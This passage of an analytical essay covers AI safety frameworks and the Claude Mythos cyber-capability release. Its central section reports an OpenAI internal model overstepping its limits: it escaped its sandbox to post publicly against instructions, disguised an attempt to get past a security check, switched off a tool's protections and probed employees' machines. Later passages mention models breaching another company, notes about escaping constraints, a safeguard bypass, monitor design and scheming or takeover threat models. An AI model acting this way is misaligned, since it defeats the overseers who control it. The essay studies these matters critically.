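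The strategy behind the policy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to adopt better practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by staying at the frontier to set this example, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He doesn't think the practices it is spreading are nearly good enough to justify that.

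Anthropic's policy has had some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months and some governments now require them. Anthropic's honesty about the change also has value, because a promise that a company privately expects to break misleads everyone who relies on it. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, has not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the commitment before seeing the consequences of keeping it.

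Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it, and late in 2026 the company postponed training its next model. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4, from July 2026, guaranteed at least 200 employees access to the full reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also specified that a model counts as highly capable only if it speeds up progress overall, so AI that merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not meet the threshold.

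### When safeguards depend on rivals

Even the 2023 policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and later versions gave more weight to competitors. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 assessed risk relative to competitors' models. The table includes the provisions they found at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic's current terms.

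| Developer and date | Situation | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards while pressing for regulation in the United States |
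| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A rival without strong safeguards is close behind | Continue, because neither commitment to delay applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model reaches a High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk; it must disclose the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt some of its own (it removed this wording in September 2025) |
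| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Adjust its security level |

These clauses rely on reasoning about marginal risk, which can be sound when the risk is deliberate misuse. A terrorist will choose the model that is easiest to abuse, so strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable one has none.

The reasoning fails for accidents, because people are harmed by whichever model they happen to use. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations with people in crisis. One handles 5% of them badly and the other 1%, so 60,000 conversations go wrong in total. If the more careful developer relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to 100,000, even though its chatbot is no worse than the other one.

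Standards can also decline in small steps. Suppose the leading models let through 1% of requests for dangerous help. One developer releases a model that lets through 1.2% and considers the added risk negligible. The next developer uses that model as its baseline and releases one that lets through 1.44%. After ten such releases, the share is about 6.2%, though no developer made its model more than a fifth worse than the one before. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would prevent it from becoming the weakest developer, but its safeguards could still drop almost to the weakest developer's level.

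To apply these clauses correctly, a developer must also determine whether a rival's model has crossed a threshold, which Anthropic could not do with certainty for its own Opus 4. It then has to judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. If it overestimates the model or overlooks a safeguard, it will weaken its own protections unnecessarily. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make these comparisons.

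European transport regulators also compare risks, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor's higher crash rate would hardly justify an airline's relaxing its maintenance.

Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If it decides that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on this argument to justify continuing, it must publish its comparison with competitors, the benefits it expects and what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. People outside management will therefore see the reasoning, though they'll depend on the company for most of the facts.

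### What outside assessors found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appeared. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The 780 scores came with supporting quotations and suggested improvements.

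Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
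| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Most companies could improve their governance quickly by copying others. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a comparable position in detail. Copying would help much less with analysing risks, where even the best practices are poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of.

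The percentages compare companies' written commitments with the practices of much older industries. They don't measure how well a company keeps those commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic's 34% score therefore indicates how little an outsider could hold the company to, but not how likely it is to cause a disaster. The researchers think the frameworks are currently more useful for developing risk management inside a company than for making it accountable to others.

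Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further and argue that the frameworks imply confidence that developers have not earned. They compare developers to people crossing a minefield who try to avoid the mines they can detect but have no adequate plan for the rest. They say developers list foreseeable dangers when they should estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has imagined, and assume a dangerous ability is absent when a test doesn't find it.

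Their best example is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required a compelling case that the threat models it left out did not pose substantial risk. Yet it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, which is not a reason to conclude that the danger is small.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probabilities of catastrophe, as NASA does for some failures, and the probability at which they would stop. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers applies here, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate them. The MIRI essay argues that even a guess should be written down where others can criticise it. This is a reasonable way to expose disagreements, provided nobody mistakes the guess for a measurement. Its authors believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster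 given current understanding, so they would probably reject most estimates low enough to permit further development.

Holden Karnofsky (2024) defends publishing imperfect policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He argues that rigorous practices could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries, and that some questions about biological weapons may be unanswerable until models that clearly pose the risk exist. He therefore wants companies to treat a safety policy like an early version of a product, which they release, try out and improve. In effect, he applies iterative deployment to the planning itself. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

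He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. Anthropic does well on frequency, with nine versions in less than three years. It has also improved its practices through experience, for example after finding that three-month intervals led to rushed tests. But revisions can weaken a policy as well as improve it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker without clear justification. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can examine each one.

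Anthropic tried out its policy and quickly discovered which tests were slow and which rules were ambiguous, but it can't find out this way whether its safeguards would stop a determined group from making a weapon.

### Why the original plan did not hold

Speculative planning worked reasonably well for the biological threshold. Anthropic identified the danger in 2023, before its models came close to posing it, and had working safeguards when it could no longer rule the danger out. Planning so far ahead caused more trouble at the higher levels, where Anthropic committed to safeguards it could not yet describe and later feared it could not build.

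Weak measurement did more damage because it left Anthropic without the clear evidence it had hoped to take to governments and competitors, which made others less likely to accept the same restrictions. Anthropic could still protect Opus 4 because it had placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

Competition best explains why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. If perfect tests had shown that a model needed security nobody could yet provide, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop, possibly for years, while its rivals continued. Better measurement would therefore have made the promise harder to keep. Without close rivals, Anthropic could have handled the uncertainty by waiting for better tests. It still promises to wait if it has a clear lead and a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe.

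## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general release

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company had first reviewed the model's alignment, apparently within 24 hours. joanv, a commenter on an online forum, questioned whether that could be enough. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not offer it to the public.

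Mythos was a general-purpose model, but it was very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone else with access to the model could have found them too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's case that the software industry needed time to prepare.

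Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code before other companies' models caught up, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to the blog Tech Trenches.

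### How capable an attacker Mythos was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the most demanding test that Mythos completed was a simulated attack on a company's network. The model had to explore the network, break into one machine after another and take over the entire network, in 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

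AISI later received a newer version of Mythos. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish much of a difference between the two versions. If they had been equally capable, the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. A second simulation provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts after every earlier model had failed.

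The simulated network was small and poorly protected, and the attacker began with a foothold inside it. Nobody defended the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, only 19% of attacks would go unnoticed, and a 30% success rate would drop to about 6%. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. However, it also limited the model's computing power and expected better results with more, so a well-funded attacker might succeed more often than the model did in the tests.

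The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's credits had paid for far more searching. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

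*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, takes the opposite view and treats the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. If Epoch is right, attackers could already find many of the flaws with public models, and withholding Mythos mainly denied them help in turning those flaws into working attacks. That would still be a good reason to withhold it, because an attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it.

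### What the partners repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

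| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

If the unchecked estimates are as reliable as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list that Anthropic's public dashboard listed only 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. Anthropic thought it had missed some patches and expected many more soon. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some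 asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes it. For a flaw reported on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, that deadline would have been 6 July, almost four weeks after a model of the same class went on general release. The delay in general release therefore helped large companies with security staff far more than it helped volunteers.

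In the meantime, business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for anyone else. The speed of a repair seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model had found the flaw.

Anthropic learned from its partners that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work, and that people now spent their time checking, reporting and repairing them. It could hardly have learned this in a laboratory. When it admitted about 150 more organisations to the programme on 2 June, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, the company said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic could learn much less about misuse from the programme, as with any trial among trusted customers.

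### Fable 5 and the government's order

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the new partners, also said the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general release, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners.

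The two announcements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable suggests what happened. Anthropic had wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. The ones it launched with were strong but not very precise. The classifiers blocked many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one would get through. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Its own testers, the American and British governments and outside firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

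On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every customer to comply because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

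The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

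Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tried the same tasks on weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and many of these models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had only given access to routine defensive tasks that the company's classifiers blocked as part of a wide safety margin.

That comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Outsiders could not judge that, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. A ban based on nationality was also a poor fit for the problem, since an American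 criminal could have used the same bypass.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained suspended (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter quoted in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable the next day, after about 18 days of suspension.

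By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If the government and Anthropic had already agreed on such a scale, they could at least have argued over the same criteria before millions of people lost access.

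### The cost to Anthropic

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which Amodei defended Anthropic's safety record. He said the company had held Mythos back for four months. According to Tech Trenches, he thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Epoch estimates that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in exploit writing and Mythos seven months ahead, a difference of four or five months. A four-month wait would use up most of a lead that size, which fits Amodei's account. But the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, and exploit writing is only one skill, so Anthropic's overall lead could have been quite different.

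The sacrifice looks smaller for two other reasons. Anthropic's staff kept using the model, so the company gave up sales and publicity but kept whatever help Mythos gave with its research. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* also raises the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to the public in April. If so, much of the delay would have happened anyway.

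Anthropic still hasn't released the unrestricted model to the public. In November 2026 it offered the latest version, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to organisations it had vetted. Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, the same model with its riskier abilities blocked or limited.

### Was the danger a sales pitch?

Big Technology also asked whether "most dangerous" had come to mean "most powerful". Tech Trenches goes further, arguing that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly coincided with product launches or financing events, though its author admits he cannot prove that the timing was deliberate.

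A common reply is that a company doesn't turn down revenue just to advertise. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, thinks Anthropic must have had a good reason to forgo so much money. This is not very persuasive if Anthropic was short of computing power or expected its new reputation to earn it more later. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that he is taking Anthropic's word. He does so because it had demonstrated many bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, which would soon have exposed a bluff.

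The independent evidence from AISI and Epoch AI is more convincing than either argument about motives. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Anthropic's partners repaired real flaws, though Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity.

### The gap between the company's model and the public's

Mowshowitz defends the delay by arguing that defenders needed access to Mythos first, because otherwise attackers with a credit card could have used it to get into almost all the world's software. Hardly anyone disputes that a delay reduces misuse in the short run, but some people who worry about AI catastrophe think it makes other dangers worse.

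The fullest version of their case is AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a blog connected with the scenario *AI 2027*. It notes that a developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. If the withheld model has goals its makers don't want, or serves the interests of a few people, it may pass those goals or loyalties on to its successor. Once the successor is capable enough to seize power, it could deceive its testers, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it or escape, so a safety check just before public release would come too late.

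Meanwhile, the public would judge AI by older models, outside researchers would be unable to study the newest ones, and a small number of companies and officials would have abilities that nobody else had. According to the post, giving access to selected partners provides few of the benefits of full release.

A given release delay matters more as progress speeds up. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer's newest model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a public model four months behind can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the developer's model could handle tasks 16 times as long.

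Officials began preparing for Mythos without having used it. Big Technology mentions reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned major banks within about a week of the announcement. A detailed announcement can therefore prompt some of the preparation that a release would, but people who cannot try a model have to rely on its maker and a few chosen testers. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had given about 200 organisations access. The early partners included many of the richest companies in the world, so critics such as those Romero anticipates complained that Anthropic was centralising AI.

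A further objection to holding models back is that it leads to a bigger jump later. That happens when a developer skips a version. If every model comes out four months late, the public gets the same series of improvements, only later. In results Epoch collected from one set of simulated attacks, Opus 4.8, a public model, scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Releasing Mythos 5 without safeguards would have taken the public from 16.6% to 36.7% in one step. Fable's safeguards prevented most of that jump, but other companies need not adopt similar ones. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

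The blog's author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but believes Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high threshold for delaying a release. Thousands of attacks on hospitals and small firms would not meet it, but preventing them could still be worth a few months' wait.

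The post says that helping rivals may be the biggest drawback of releasing models early. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and leaves the leader less room to be cautious. The post tentatively concludes that the benefits of release outweigh the drawbacks, and recommends that a developer delay public access only if it also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors giving the public access before the developer's own researchers. With Mythos, Anthropic's staff got access first, and had been using the model for 15 weeks when Fable came out.

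## OpenAI's long-running model: failures found through limited internal use

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI also had a model that only its staff could use. The model could work on one problem for very long periods without help, and in May the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that the model had acted against instructions, and that the company had suspended its use and later restored it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment in which a limited group of employees took the place of customers.

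### What the model did

OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, its task, taken from a public contest, was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, should have kept it from reaching the site, but after an hour it found a way out and posted its work.

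OpenAI quickly closed the posting but could not undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the posting. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the posting while another company was testing the model. The disclosure did no obvious harm.

On another occasion the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security check blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. It told the user what it was doing and why, and gave the same explanation in its written reasoning.

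In both cases the model was pursuing its assigned task, and its openness made the second failure easy to diagnose. Persistence alone can make such failures much more common. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, while an equally capable model that makes 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. A test that ends after a few minutes would hardly distinguish the two.

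### From the pause to renewed access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models retained instructions less well as sessions grew longer, and trained this one to retain them. This finding was useful because a model that loses an instruction needs a different fix from one that retains the instruction but works around it.

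OpenAI's older safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss a violation spread across many actions that each looked acceptable. The company therefore built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let it continue. The user is also the person who most wants the task finished, though OpenAI made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

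False alarms are a bigger problem in long sessions. If a check wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions, it will interrupt about 63% of sessions that contain a thousand such actions. OpenAI made the first version of its check deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the check.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed what it called "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. In one of these, the model started a coding tool with its protections switched off, which the task did not require. In another, it explored other machines on the network without a good reason and tried to access some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it tried to stop every process it had permission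 to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

The last two examples were mild partly because the model failed. "Low severity" may still be a fair description, but a company that grades attempts by their results will underrate those that failed only by luck.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not publish how many employees had used the model, how often the model misbehaved, how many situations the company replayed, or what share of bad actions the monitor caught before and after the changes. It also reported no outside check of the results.

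Without those numbers, the replay is weak evidence that the model was safe to use again. If OpenAI replayed 20 independent situations and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to the same incidents it replayed, so good results may not carry over to new ones. A fairer test would have replayed only incidents set aside before the engineers began work on the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay. A session without incident may therefore mean that the retraining worked, or only that the model happened to do something else.

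Outsiders began examining OpenAI's internal monitoring the day after the post appeared. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. It also reports that the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

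### Did the episode support iterative deployment?

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Because use was limited, OpenAI could switch the model off without taking anything from paying customers, whereas its attempt to retire GPT-4o had provoked a public protest. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though doing so slowed its own progress (quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

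But limiting the number of users didn't keep the consequences inside OpenAI, because the model needed only one session to reach a public website. Monitoring let OpenAI respond quickly, but only after the model had acted.

The post also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that only use could have revealed the problem. The model posted to GitHub during an internal evaluation, and its attempt to obtain private solutions also involved a system for scoring answers. Neither happened during an employee's ordinary work. A long enough test therefore did expose the behaviour, though that test measured the model's skill and ran in an environment with a route to the internet.

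Planners also had reason to look for it. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" among the abilities that could pose risks of severe harm. OpenAI classed both as research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. About a year later, it had a model that combined the two. Nobody could have predicted that a contest's instructions would conflict with OpenAI's, but testers could still have given the model a long task, put a restriction in its way and checked whether it complied.

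This is easy to say in hindsight, and a test designed in advance might not have revealed that the model was forgetting its instructions. The episode is good evidence for keeping early access small and having a way to stop the model, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI had to give the model to employees to find these failures. OpenAI's remedy included longer tests, which are an improvement in planning.

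Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub posting at least ten weeks after it happened, so OpenAI had probably already seen the problem when it announced the mathematical result. OpenAI has long argued that releasing models in steps helps society adapt. When a model is used only internally, however, the public learns only what the company chooses to publish, and other developers building persistent models did not have this warning in the meantime. The day after disclosing the GitHub posting, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which models under test had broken into another company's systems.

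### Why use inside the company counts as deployment

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing an AI model just before public release is too late to prevent some serious harms. Most safety testing of consumer products takes place before sale because the buyer faces most of the danger, but an AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it. An AI agent with an unintended goal could sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control, possibly even during training.

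METR added that a company can end the risk of internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights early and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considered tests before release necessary.

Three months later Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a longer account, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most capable models internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work is very valuable, and a developer that is ahead can use it to extend its lead.

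Models used inside a company also tend to have more freedom. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may let a model read private code, run programs or start training another model. At OpenAI, staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

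Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end very badly. A company might unknowingly let a scheming model automate its AI research and shape later models, or its research might speed up so much that the company gained enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Both are close to the dangers the AI Futures blog later raised about Mythos.

In 2025 both scenarios were largely hypothetical. OpenAI's long-running model is evidence for a simpler claim, that an unreleased model can affect people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. The episode doesn't establish that models scheme, since this one announced what it was doing. Transformer cites a more troubling Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use had left notes, apparently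 for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints.

Developers can reasonably reply that they know who their employees are, can record everything a model does and can shut it down at once. These are real advantages over a public release, but they depend on the monitoring. METR has begun to test such defences. Wiblin (2026) describes an exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for a way to run unauthorised copies there.

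METR and the AI Futures blog share a concern about secret internal use but propose different remedies. METR wants models tested before internal use, which delays everyone, including the developer's own researchers. The blog's proposal is for developers to release models to the public sooner, which lets those researchers keep working and relies on outsiders to notice problems.

### What laws and developers now require

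The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so employees' use does not count. Large developers must still publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also describe how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Transformer reports that an earlier draft would have made companies' regular risk summaries public, but legislators dropped this requirement after the industry objected.

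The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison and on Transformer's report.

| Law | Duties concerning internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Send the state confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Sets no minimum standard for safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Registration identifies developers but not their internal models |
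| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2028, undergo outside audits of whether the company follows its own plan | Auditors need not judge whether the plan is good |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

The European rules may reach further than the American ones, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial development should not qualify, but the boundary remains untested.

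They also identify a problem that better definitions would not solve. A public model usually changes in distinct versions, whereas a company can retrain an internal one every day and keep connecting it to new tools. A model that the company assessed in January may have very different abilities by March. The developer largely decides which changes are important enough to report, and can treat each small change as too minor to count.

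OpenAI probably did not have to report the GitHub posting under California law. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or some other actual harm. One instead covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attempt to disguise an action from a security check comes closer, but OpenAI could argue that a model that tells its user about the disguise has not deceived anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe was no higher.

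The companies' own rules have similar gaps. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lets staff use a model if the remaining risk is acceptable. A model reaches the middle tier for loss of control if it matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The long-running model had left its sandbox but might not have reached this tier, because it wrote down its intentions. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

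Google DeepMind and Anthropic already reviewed models before at least some internal use, and OpenAI has since tightened its own rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before internal deployment, and monitoring whenever an internal model uses tools.

OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside assessors before release. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first task is to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will send six people for four months. One of the claims they will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

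Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information, including the evidence for those conclusions. OpenAI cannot remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that these agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

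## The Hugging Face breach: harm done during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, in a test meant to protect people and companies outside OpenAI. During the test, the models broke into and harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share.

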